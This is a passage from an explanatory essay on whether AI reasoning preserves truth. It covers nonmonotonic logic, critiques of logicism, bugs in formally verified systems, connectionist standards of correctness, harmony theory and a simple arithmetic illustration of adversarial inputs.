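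The conclusion is often more probable than the bound guarantees, because the bound assumes nothing about how the errors are related. If the hundred premises were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and if they could only be false all together, it would be 0.99. The conclusion may also be true for reasons the argument leaves out. But a single improbable premise can weaken the guarantee even in a short argument. If the 90% error rate that Porter and colleagues reported for penicillin allergy records applies to Ann's record, the first premise has an uncertainty of 0.9, and the highest probability her derivation can guarantee for its conclusion is 0.1, even if the other premises are certain.

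A program can do better by calculating with probabilities directly, but it may need too many of them. For n statements that may each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a complete description needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. Three statements need 7. For 450 statements, as many as MYCIN had rules, the number of probabilities is 136 digits long. Designers reduce this number by assuming that many statements do not directly affect one another, but these assumptions are further premises that can also be false.

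### Rules with exceptions

Some premises are false as universal rules but too useful to give up. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) gives the field's standard example, in which people conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. They withdraw the conclusion if Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and may want to restore it if the penguin has found a jet pack.

In classical logic, "all birds fly" contradicts the existence of a flightless penguin, with the consequences described above. The rule could instead list exceptions such as penguins, ostriches, dead birds, and birds with broken wings, but nobody could complete the list. Worse, the program would have to prove that Tweety was none of these before it could conclude that Tweety flies. John McCarthy, who had argued since the 1950s that programs should represent common sense in logic, called this the qualification problem. A workable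 default must let the program draw a conclusion when it has no sign of an exception, but new information can always reveal one. Such reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

McCarthy observes in *Circumscription* that people and intelligent programs must often assume that the only objects with some property are those they can show to have it. For Tweety, the designer introduces a predicate "abnormal" and writes that every bird that is not abnormal flies. Many interpretations make this rule and "Tweety is a bird" true, including some where Tweety is abnormal and doesn't fly. Circumscription considers only the minimal ones, in which "abnormal" applies to no more objects than the premises require. Tweety flies in all of these, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, Tweety is abnormal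 in every interpretation that makes the premises true, so the program drops its earlier conclusion and no contradiction arises.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, adds default rules to the ordinary rules of inference. One such rule might let a program conclude that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird and nothing the program accepts contradicts that conclusion. Default rules can block one another, so the same premises may support more than one set of conclusions, depending on which rule the program applies first.

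Circumscription and default logic preserve truth in a weaker sense than classical logic. Classical entailment requires the conclusion to hold in every interpretation that makes the premises true, while circumscription requires it to hold only in the minimal ones, those with as little abnormality as possible. If the world contains no more abnormality than the premises require, true premises lead to true conclusions. But a program told only that Tweety is a bird and that birds normally fly will conclude that Tweety flies. If Tweety is a penguin, the program has drawn a false conclusion from true premises without breaking a rule. A default rule likewise preserves truth only in normal cases. Neither method includes an estimate of how often cases are normal, so neither has an equivalent of Adams's bound.

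A minimal interpretation can also be the wrong one. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, describes an example by Vladimir Lifschitz with three toy blocks on a table. The first action puts block A on block B, and the second puts B on block C. A block with something on top of it can't move, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Otherwise, each action succeeds unless something abnormal happens. We expect the first action to succeed and block the second, which requires one abnormality, the failure of the second action. But in another minimal interpretation, the first action fails for no reason and the second succeeds, which also requires just one abnormality. Circumscription therefore can't determine which action succeeded.

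The cause, as McCarthy notes, is a symmetry in the axioms. "If the first action succeeds, the second does not" has the same truth conditions as "the actions do not both succeed", which treats the two alike. Our expectation depends on causal order, which the axioms' truth conditions do not include. McCarthy fixes this by minimising abnormality in the first action before the second. This gives the right result, but he could not say in general where such priorities should come from. Always favouring earlier events would work for some programs, but people also reason from the present to the past.

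Hanks and McDermott (1986) gave a similar example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. By default, facts stay as they are until something changes them, so the gun should still be loaded and Fred should die. But an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives is equally minimal. Hanks and McDermott complained that researchers had studied the technical properties of nonmonotonic logics in detail but had mostly not applied them to practical problems to see whether they gave the expected results.

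### McDermott's retreat from logicism

By 1987, McDermott had lost confidence in the programme he had defended in 1978. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) traces the programme to Patrick Hayes's proposal for an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. Tarskian semantics would fix what the sentences meant, so researchers could study this knowledge without first building programs to use it. McDermott rejected as false the plan's unstated premise that a large part of thought is deductive, writing that "very few interesting inferences are deductions."

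*Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987) discusses one of McDermott's examples, whether a paper clip can serve as a key chain. The answer depends on topology, geometry and the properties of materials: whether the wire bends, fits through the hole in a key, and keeps the keys from slipping off. Axioms for each subject have countless consequences and do not determine which of them matter here. A logicist could add a "meta-theory", further axioms about how to use the first ones. McDermott replied that there was nothing useful to say about meta-theories in general. If they could be of any kind and any power, he thought, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all."

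None of this affects Tarski's definition of truth or the soundness of the rules. McDermott questioned how much reasoning the rules cover, and his critics disagreed about that and about what should follow. McCarthy was "not discouraged". He had never expected the logical approach to be easy, and he pointed out that McDermott had not specified an alternative that solved the same problems. He also admitted that he would carry on partly because logic was what he knew how to do.

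*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, makes a better argument by considering which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, rather than which are already deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may picture a triangle with equal sides and see that its angles are equal, but Euclid's methods turn the same inference into a deduction. Recognising from its code that a program tests for prime numbers became a deduction once the programming language had a formal semantics. Common-sense physics might also become deductive, although the note predicts that this will take many years of "painfully slow progress".

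This is convincing for subjects where somebody can do that work. It helps less with a doctor who infers measles from a rash. Adding the premise that nothing else causes such a rash makes the inference valid, but it moves all the uncertainty into that premise. Platzer, writing nearly four decades later, is also pessimistic about common sense. He thinks symbolic AI would be perfect at common-sense reasoning once somebody had formalised all the relevant parts of the world, but he considers formalising them nearly infeasible.

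Bobrow and Stefik thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They argued that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound, but doesn't provide a way to find it or to choose between candidate solutions. For those tasks, a program needs search methods that can incorporate specialised knowledge. They also rejected the idea of writing that knowledge down before building the program. Much of what an expert knows is missing from textbooks, and in their experience one discovers it by building a program, letting the expert work with it, and seeing where its behaviour differs from the expert's.

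Moore (1982) had earlier defended a narrower role for logic, which was to reason about situations that a program knows only in part. For example, a surgeon's record might state that Ben is allergic to latex or to the anaesthetic. A program cannot look up which one it is, but it can still draw conclusions from the record.

McDermott had counted Doyle's truth maintenance system as part of the logicist enterprise, and Doyle mostly agreed with McDermott's critique. But in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) objects that both McDermott and the logicists misunderstood reasoning. Reasoning is something an agent does, so the right question about an inference is whether it is rational to make it. Most valid inferences are a waste of time, and two agents with the same beliefs can behave intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want. Doyle therefore treats a default as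 a preference for making a certain assumption. If he is right, truth-preservation is not the standard for defaults, since a preference is neither true nor false, and the designer has to justify the preference by what it achieves.

### Searches that may not end

Even with true premises and no exceptions, a program has to find the derivation. In a logic without "for all", a program can in principle check every combination of true and false for the basic sentences. Three sentences give 8 combinations, but 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern solvers avoid most of this work on many practical problems. No known method is fast on every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists think none exists.

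A more basic limit is that no program can always determine whether a set of first-order premises entails a given conclusion, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936. Because first-order logic has a complete proof system, a program that generates all derivations in order of length will eventually find one for any conclusion that the premises entail. If the premises do not entail the conclusion, the program may search forever. Turing's proof describes the steps of any computation in first-order premises, with "the computation stops" as the conclusion. A general test for entailment could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing had shown no program can do.

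Defaults make this worse. Before concluding that Tweety flies, a program using default logic must establish that it cannot derive the opposite, and a first-order search may never confirm that. Doyle lists this uncomputability among McDermott's complaints and claims that his own treatment of defaults as preferences avoids it.

A designer can guarantee that the program stops by restricting the language. Ann's rule base, for example, has finitely many names and no way of constructing new objects, so the program can derive only finitely many facts. But such a language cannot express much of mathematics. The alternative is to keep the expressive language and impose a time limit. The program may then stop before finding a proof that exists, and an allergy checker could fail to give a warning as a result.

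### Bugs in verified software

Formal verification applies deduction to programs. Developers write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and prove that the code meets it. Software called a verifier checks the proof. One would expect truth-preservation to be most useful here, because the premises are about code rather than patients and the properties that matter usually have exact definitions.

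Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, and a protocol governs how they stay in agreement when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the systems while a testing tool duplicated network packets and caused disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of looking. None was in a protocol, although they had searched for protocol bugs specifically.

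Eleven of the bugs were in or around the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified function. The proof did not cover memory use, and the server crashed when another machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

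Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not forbid the server from carrying out the same request twice. The code did prevent this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, the program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But a server that met the specification could still add 2 to a counter when asked to add 1. In Chapar, an example program was supposed to check that a photo was visible whenever the post announcing it was. By mistake, it checked the post instead, at a point it reached only when the post was visible, so the check always succeeded, whether or not the photo was visible.

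The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover and libraries built for different types of processor, so the prover crashed. The tool that ran the prover read only the first line of the output, which reported no errors, and missed the later line reporting the crash. As a result, it passed every program, even one that asserted "false". The third bug made the verifier report that files had passed when a user interrupted it from the keyboard.

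These are small numbers from research prototypes, but the location of the bugs suggests that the proofs were effective. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs in their sample were in protocols. They don't compare the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features. They suggest that verified parts fail less often because a mistake in the code goes unnoticed only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. An earlier study they cite tested 11 compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert, a compiler with a formal correctness proof.

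The remedy is to test the assumptions behind the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool damages the code and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the specification is probably missing something. This can be slow. For one IronFleet function, the tool needed an average of 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection against duplicates and still passed verification. Other tests check that the verifier rejects programs that ought to fail.

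The study did not examine the core of the provers, so finding no bugs there is weak evidence that none exist. IronFleet's verifier relies on Z3, a solver that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. If Z3 wrongly reports that there is none, the verifier may accept a false claim about the code. Testers have found errors of this kind in Z3 and other solvers by giving them formulas constructed to have a known answer. Proof assistants have had similar errors. The developers of Coq, which checked the proofs for Verdi and Chapar, keep a list of past critical bugs, some of which let users prove a contradiction and therefore, by explosion, anything. To reduce the risk, a solver can output its proof for a much smaller program to check. But the proofs can be very large and take a long time to check, and the smaller program must itself be correct.

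## Success in place of truth in connectionist systems

A reader can check a derivation line by line because every line is a sentence that is true or false. A neural network can't be checked this way because it stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers and so aren't true or false. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed another standard for such systems, under which an internal state represents the world correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of a long article, and Smolensky warned that it would be absurd to treat them as definitive, but they give a reason for judging a network by its results alone.

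### Correct relative to a goal

Smolensky begins by distinguishing a mind from other complicated physical systems. A river responds sensitively to its surroundings, but flowing downhill is about the only thing it does in all of them. A cockroach keeps getting food and oxygen and reproducing "over an annoyingly extensive range of environments". A goal, in this sense, is a condition that a system tends to maintain, whether or not anything in the system represents it.

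A particularly important goal for networks is prediction, inferring the missing part of a situation from partial information. For example, Ann's network uses her test result, earlier prescriptions and allergy entry to predict whether a doctor would prescribe amoxicillin. On Smolensky's hypothesis, a state of such a network is correct to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. Correctness therefore comes in degrees and depends on the goal. If the network is good at predicting what doctors prescribe but bad at predicting what patients tolerate, the same state is largely correct for the first goal and largely incorrect for the second.

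The designer of a connectionist system asks how to set the weights so that the network meets its goals, rather than how to guarantee that each step of inference preserves truth. Smolensky proposes using learning procedures to set them, and he gives statistical inference the role that logical inference has in a symbolic system. Suppose 900 of 1,000 past patients with the same entries as Ben received amoxicillin. "Yes" is then the best prediction for Ben, and a network that outputs it has made the correct statistical inference, although the same output will be wrong for about one such patient in ten.

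Smolensky claims that, for suitable networks, one can prove that the computation is valid "in a sense directly comparable to symbolic proof". One of his networks answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, and he reports that it provably reaches the right answer if the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time. The two kinds of guarantee are similar in form, since each ensures a good result under certain conditions. But a sound rule guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true, while statistical inference generally guarantees only the best available guess, provided that the statistics in the weights match the environment. That guess can be false even when every input is true.

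Smolensky also sees an advantage for the connectionist account over the logical one. Proof theory explains how someone gets from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", but not how they came to accept "if p, then q". In Ann's rule base, a person had to supply the general rule about drug classes. A network learns its counterpart of the rule from examples, so a single theory can cover both learning the rule and using it. This is a gain, because much of the trouble with symbolic systems comes from their premises. Learning from examples also makes the guarantee depend on the environment that the examples came from.

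### The argument and its premises

Laid out in steps, the position is roughly this:

1. A system is cognitive only if it keeps many goal conditions satisfied in many kinds of environment.
2. Its internal states represent the environment correctly to the extent that it meets those goals.
3. Good inference preserves correct representation.
4. A network's weights determine whether it meets its goals.
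5. So to ask whether a network's inferences preserve truth is to ask how to set its weights so that it meets its goals.

The first premise requires a way of counting goals. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a defence of the symbolic approach from the same period, object that on a generous count even a river has many goals. Getting halfway to the sea could be one, covering half of the remaining distance another, and so on. They think the relevant difference is that people have states that represent goals and help to cause what people do. Ann's network has no such state. The hospital chose the network's goal, so its states are correct or incorrect relative to what the hospital wants. This doesn't necessarily defeat the proposal, since people also supply the interpretation of a rule base, but it means that success is no more intrinsic to the machine than truth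 is.

The fourth premise holds only for a given environment. For example, the network that relies on Ann's ward instead of her allergy predicts well only until the hospital moves its patients. Smolensky allows for this by requiring success in various conditions. By that standard, the ward network's states are less correct than those of a network that uses the allergy entry. The standard is hard to apply in practice because somebody must decide which conditions count.

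A deeper problem with the third premise is that truth-preservation is a test of individual steps, whereas a state's grade under the second premise depends on how well the whole system does. If all the states share one grade, no step can lead from a good state to a bad one, so "preserving" correctness places no constraint on individual steps. The conclusion therefore replaces a test of steps with a test of the system. Smolensky seems content with this.

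### Tracing a failure

When a network fails to meet its goals, he writes, one cannot in general trace the failure to a particular state or part of a state. Ann's single unit shows why, though it is far simpler than the networks he has in mind. Suppose training has left the allergy entry with a weight of only −2. A patient who has tested positive for streptococcus, has had amoxicillin before and has a recorded allergy gets a sum of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and a score of 0.73, so the unit outputs "yes" where the label is "no". Lowering any one of the three weights by 2 would correct the error by bringing the sum to −1 and the score to 0.27. Nothing about this patient shows that the allergy weight is at fault. A standard training rule lowers all three weights by the same amount, because all three inputs were 1, and training on other patients has to raise the streptococcus weight again.

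Smolensky calls this the assignment of blame problem, a term from Minsky, and counts its solution among the main achievements of learning procedures. They solve it in the sense that the weights eventually reach suitable values, but they do not identify a false belief. He suspects that networks would need much less training if someone could specify which rule they had broken as well as the right answer.

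He compares a network to a scientific theory, which also succeeds or fails at prediction as a whole. The comparison applies to symbolic systems too, since logic doesn't show which of Ann's premises is to blame for a false conclusion. But people can then check each premise separately, because each has truth conditions of its own. On Smolensky's hypothesis, a single state of a network has no separate standard against which to check it. (Researchers have since searched trained networks for states that represent truth, which assumes that he was too pessimistic.)

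### The predator alarm

The second premise, that meeting goals makes a state correct, runs into difficulty when some mistakes are worse than others. Imagine a small animal with an internal alarm that sends it running to its burrow when it hears a rustle in the grass. Running when there is no predator loses it 1 unit of feeding time, and failing to run from a predator is a loss of 100 units. If p is the chance that a rustle comes from a predator, the expected loss is 1 − p from sounding the alarm and 100p from staying silent. Sounding the alarm has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < 100p, or p > 1/101, which is just under 1%.

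Suppose that 2% of rustles come from predators and the animal can't tell which. Suppose also that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed predator does 100. Over 1,000 rustles, an alarm that always sounds leads to 980 units of harm, and one that never sounds leads to 2,000. The animal is therefore better off with the alarm that always sounds. But if the alarm state means "there is a predator", it is false 980 times out of 1,000, while "there is no predator" would have been true 980 times.

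A defender of Smolensky can answer that this misreads the state, which may mean "the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101". That is true for all 1,000 rustles. On this reading, truth and success agree again, even when sounding the alarm is a bad policy. If only 0.5% of rustles came from predators, the state would be false, and sounding the alarm every time would lead to a loss of 995, compared with 500 for staying silent.

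Truth and success coincide only in expected results, however. On a night with ten independent rustles, there is an 82% chance that none comes from a predator. If none does, the alarm makes the animal lose 10 units for nothing, even though "the chance exceeds 1 in 101" was true each time. To keep truth and success together, the defender has to define success as the lowest expected loss given the actual chance of a predator. The state is then correct because it gets that chance right, which is truth in the ordinary sense, and the animal succeeds as a result. The new reading therefore still counts the alarm as correct, but only by relying on the notion that success was supposed to replace.

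Which inferences are valid depends on whether an alarm means that an animal is present or only that the chance of one exceeds a threshold. If the alarms mean that a snake and a hawk are present, the step from "snake" and "hawk" to "snake and hawk" preserves truth. Suppose instead that each alarm means the chance of its animal exceeds 1 in 101. Both may be true, at 2% each. But if snakes and hawks turn up independently, the chance of both at once is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is far below the threshold, so the conclusion is false even though both premises are true.

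Behaviour in a single task can also fail to settle what an internal state means. An animal's estimates of risk might all be ten times too high, but if it runs only when the estimate exceeds 10 in 101, it runs from the same rustles as an animal with accurate estimates and a threshold of 1 in 101. We could say that its estimates are false, or that the state we read as "20%" means "2%". If the animal also used these estimates to decide whether to feed at dusk, with no matching correction, it would miss meals that were worth the risk. Smolensky's insistence on many goals in many environments helps because each further use of a state rules out some readings of it.

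### Churchland's maps

The philosopher Paul Churchland also wanted a substitute for truth that suits networks. As Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman describe his proposal in a 2011 conference paper, a representation succeeds in the way a map does, rather than by producing successful behaviour. A street map is good if distances on paper correspond to distances in the town. In a network with a layer of hidden units between input and output, each input produces a pattern of activity in that layer, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The network represents its subject successfully if the distances between these points preserve similarities between the things represented. In a network that has learned about antibiotics, for example, the point for amoxicillin should lie closer to the point for ampicillin, another penicillin, than to the point for doxycycline. Because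 success depends on the relations among many points, a single point cannot be a successful representation on its own.

This version handles the predator alarm better than Smolensky's does. An animal's map could arrange sounds by how closely they resemble those of real predators, and its accuracy would not depend on how much the animal loses from a false alarm. An animal with a good map could still sensibly run from 98 harmless rustles in every 100.

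Guarini and his colleagues tested the idea on networks with 60 hidden units each, which sorted 89 photographs of faces into male and female. One network trained on 44 images and classified the other 45, while a second trained on the 45 and classified the 44. Each got about 89% of its new images right, but they grouped the faces differently in their hidden layers. Two more networks started from different random weights and trained on all 89 images. Both classified every image correctly, and they could still end up with different groupings. Guarini and his colleagues conclude that people can judge how reliable a network is without knowing how its hidden layer groups the inputs, much as we don't need to examine a two-year-old's brain to say that she knows how to tell boys from girls.

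Their other objection is that "distance" has several definitions. Suppose a network with two hidden units represents three faces as the points A = (0, 0), B = (3, 3) and C = (0, 5). Measured in a straight line, A is 4.2 from B and 5 from C, so A most resembles B. Adding the differences along each axis instead puts A 6 from B and 5 from C, so A most resembles C. There is an obvious way to measure distance in a town, and a driver whose map shows an exit 10 kilometres away when it is 100 metres away will probably miss it. But nobody has shown which measure is right for faces, so it is unclear what would make a map of them accurate.

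The experiment is small, and the perfect scores were on images the networks had trained on. The paper also acknowledges that different groupings might preserve different real similarities among faces. Sorting faces into two classes requires little of a map, whereas a street map has to work for journeys between any two addresses. The results count against the paper's main target, which is defining reliability by the map, but they don't settle whether good maps explain why some networks are reliable over a wide range of tasks.

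Correct distances are not quite enough even for a street map. A mirror image of the map preserves every distance, but anyone who follows it will turn left where they should turn right. Something besides the distances must determine which point stands for which place. In a network, the connections from the input can do this, but then part of the explanation again concerns what each state stands for. This is the notion of denotation that Field found missing from Tarski's account.

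### Fodor and Pylyshyn on valid inference

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if a network met its goals and mostly drew valid conclusions in doing so, nothing in its design would explain why the conclusions were valid. In a symbolic system, a single rule lets the system infer P from any sentence of the form "P and Q". The rule applies because of the sentence's form, so it works equally well for "P and Q and R". People seem to reason in the same uniform way. If they can infer that John went shopping when they hear that he went with one other person or with three others, they can also infer it when they hear that he went with two.

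A connectionist network might have one unit for each proposition, with activity in the unit labelled "P and Q" activating the unit labelled "P". A further unit, labelled "P and Q and R", may or may not have a connection to "P". The labels are only there for human readers. The units themselves have no parts in common, so either connection can exist without the other. The architecture would allow a network to simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or to simplify only premises it acquired on a particular day of the week. Without a notion of logical form, Fodor and Pylyshyn write, it is "a mystery" that minds don't have such gaps. Connectionists could stipulate that every network must have the full set of connections, but they would then have to explain what enforces the stipulation. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the only mechanism known to do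 so was symbolic architecture.

Smolensky replies that the argument applies only to networks with a separate unit for each proposition. In the networks he favours, a pattern across many units represents each thing, and the pattern has parts. In an example he takes from Pylyshyn, the pattern for a cup with coffee might include units for a hot liquid, a burnt smell, an upright container with a handle, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a somewhat different pattern, because no porcelain is involved. The representation of coffee therefore changes with its context, but Smolensky argues that the versions overlap enough for the network to process them in similar ways.

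Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that similarity is too weak for valid inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings are merely similar, someone must say what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion. It isn't enough that both relations are transitive, meaning that if they hold between A and B and between B and C, they hold between A and C. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

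The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine make a related argument in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article. If the parts found in a network's patterns do not help explain its behaviour, they argue, the appearance of structure is "accidental and unexplained". Smolensky does say that the overlap between the coffee patterns is responsible for their similar effects, so he gives the parts some role in the explanation. But overlap explains why inferences usually turn out alike, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why they always should.

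Gärdenfors gives a more constructive reply in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*. He treats patterns of activity as propositions and defines "P and Q" as the pattern in which each unit takes the higher of its activity levels in P and Q. The network infers P from an input if the pattern it settles into, with the input held fixed, contains P. The pattern for a conjunction such as "P and Q and R" therefore always contains P, however many parts the conjunction has, so the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe cannot occur.

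One of his examples, a network of four units, fits the case of Tweety, although he labels the patterns with Greek letters. Let activity in units 1 and 2 mean "bird", activity in units 2 and 3 "flies", and activity in unit 4 "penguin". Unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly. Given "bird", the network turns on unit 3 and so infers "flies", but given "bird and penguin", it leaves unit 3 off. The network therefore withdraws a conclusion when it gets more information, as default logic does, although nobody has written a default rule.

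The guarantee for "and" amounts only to the input staying active, and it does not extend to every valid form of reasoning. Gärdenfors defines "P or Q" as what the two patterns have in common, and he gives a network in which reasoning by cases fails. P consists of units 1 and 2, and Q of units 2 and 3. Units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4, while unit 2 inhibits it less strongly. Unit 4 comes on given P and also given Q, but it stays off given "P or Q", because the two patterns share only unit 2. The definition of "or" may be at fault, but the person interpreting the network chooses that definition. Gärdenfors himself holds that units merely activate one another and that inference appears only when someone reads the patterns as propositions.

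Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had objected that the parts of such patterns cannot cause anything, because the network never produces them separately. Gärdenfors compares this to claiming that when someone multiplies 123 by 45 on a pocket calculator, only the symbols entered cause the display to show "5535", and the electronics play no part. He is right that the electronics cause the result. But engineers designed them so that the display would always agree with arithmetic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for this sort of explanation for networks.

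Training may explain why a network respects a logical rule. If a network meets its goals more often when it treats all "and" sentences alike, training will tend to push the weights that way, so its respect for the rule is not an accident. But the training examples limit how far this goes. A network trained only on conjunctions of two or three sentences can perform perfectly in training and still fail on conjunctions of five. The symbolic rule covers conjunctions of every length, whereas someone has to test the network on longer ones to find out whether it handles them.

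## How networks tolerate error

In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, and a missing premise can leave a program with no answer. Smolensky claimed that suitable networks give sensible answers in both cases because their connections act as soft constraints. A soft constraint is a weighted preference that other preferences can override, unlike a rule, which must hold. A positive connection between two units favours states in which both are active, and a negative connection disfavours them. The size of the weight determines the strength of the preference.

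### The best fit

A single soft constraint implies nothing on its own, since others may outweigh it. Smolensky's best-fit principle therefore applies to all the constraints together. Given an input, the network outputs the set of conclusions that, as a whole, best fits the input according to the statistics in its connections. His harmony theory makes this exact with a function H, the harmony, which assigns a number to every possible set of conclusions and is highest for the best set.

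Suppose Clara's hospital record lists a penicillin allergy but also notes that she took her last course of penicillin without a reaction. A small invented network has three units, each with the value +1 for true or −1 for false:

- a: Clara's record is accurate.
- b: Clara is allergic to penicillins.
- c: Clara reacted to her last course of penicillin.

Its harmony is H = 2ab + bc − 1.5ac. The term 2ab adds 2 when a and b have the same value and subtracts 2 when they differ, because the record lists the allergy. The term bc favours equal values for b and c, because people with an allergy tend to react. The last term favours different values for a and c, because the record denies a reaction. If the hospital trusts the record and fixes a at +1, four states remain:

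| b (allergic) | c (reacted) | 2ab | bc | −1.5ac | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| + | − | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| − | + | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| − | − | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The best fit is that Clara is allergic and did not react, which breaks only the weakest constraint, the one between b and c. If the three constraints were strict rules, they would contradict each other, because b would have to equal a, c equal b, and c differ from a.

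The network doesn't need to list all the states. Unit b receives 2a + c from the other two units, c receives b − 1.5a, and each takes the sign of what it receives. If the network starts with b at −1 and c at +1, b receives 3 and switches to +1. Then c receives −0.5 and switches to −1, and neither unit changes again. In other networks, this procedure can stop before reaching the highest harmony. With H = 3bc + b + c, the state (−,−) has a harmony of 1, and changing either unit alone lowers it to −3, although (+,+) would reach 5. In harmony theory, the units therefore behave partly at random, with a "computational temperature" that falls to zero as the network settles. Early random changes can move the network out of a poor state.

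Suppose an allergist tests Clara and finds no allergy, which adds the term −2b. The harmony of "allergic, no reaction" falls to 0.5, and that of "not allergic, no reaction" rises to 2.5. This reverses the network's earlier conclusion, so its inference is nonmonotonic, like that of Gärdenfors's network for Tweety. But the result depends on the strengths. If the test's term were only −0.5b, "allergic" would still win, by 2 to 1. With the rule base, the hospital needed a policy for choosing between an old record and a new finding. In the network, the weights set that policy, and they can be wrong. If 90% of penicillin allergy records are mistaken, as Porter and colleagues reported, a strength of 2 for the link between record and allergy is probably too high. At 0.5, the network's answer would be "not allergic" even before the test.

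This is a simplified, pairwise form of harmony theory. Smolensky's own networks have two kinds of unit. Feature units represent the situation, and each "knowledge atom" stands for a small pattern of features that can occur together.

### The circuit network

Smolensky's network, which he and Mary Riley described in 1984, uses this design to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit. A typical question is what happens to the voltages if a certain resistance increases. The feature units represent whether each current, voltage or resistance goes up, goes down or stays the same. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so "resistance up, voltage the same, current down" is a permitted pattern. The pattern "resistance up, current up, voltage down" is impossible, so no knowledge atom represents it. The network contains no formula for Ohm's law, only many atoms whose patterns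 agree with it. The designers built in this knowledge instead of training the network.

The states with the highest harmony are those that obey all the circuit laws. Only one of them fits a well-posed question, so the network always finds the right answer if it has unlimited time. Its units change value hundreds of times before it reaches that answer. Groups of these changes settle the parts of the answer one after another, in essentially the order in which a symbolic program would apply its rules.

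If the question contains contradictory information, no available state obeys every law, and the network settles on one that satisfies as many as possible. Smolensky writes that it can violate Ohm's law if it has to, but otherwise won't. If the question gives too little information, several states are equally good, and the network settles on one of them. The less time the network has, the more likely it is to stop at a wrong answer.

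He counts all of this as an advantage over "brittle" symbolic systems, but the advantage is less clear when the network has too little information. If the question leaves open whether a voltage rises or falls, the network's final state still contains one of the two answers, and the user can't tell from that state that it is a guess. When a symbolic program derives neither answer, the user can at least see that something is missing. The user could run the network several times to see whether its answer varies, but would first have to suspect a problem.

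People sometimes want a guess. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton built a network from people's descriptions of imagined rooms, using 40 features such as windows and toilets. Given only that a room has a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state representing a room that also has a coffee cup and no fireplace. The premises don't entail this, but most people would probably guess the same.

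Today's large models also have to combine conflicting evidence, though they do not compute a harmony function. They can follow the wrong evidence, as when the models in Gurram's test reported a polyp that the question mentioned but the edited image no longer showed.

### Noisy input and adversarial examples

*Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI* (Wang, Yang and Wu, 2022), a survey of systems that combine logic with networks, describes connectionist systems as fault-tolerant and robust against noisy data. These terms cover several separate abilities. A network might cope with static in a photograph but not with wrong labels in training, or with both but not with damage to its weights.

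Suppose a single unit classifies pictures of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, each weight is +1 or −1, and the unit outputs "yes" if the weighted sum is above 0. For one picture, the sum is 20. If random noise raises or lowers every pixel by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the answer stays "yes". But someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by the same amount, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. All of these changes lower the sum, so it falls by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, to −80, and the answer becomes "no".

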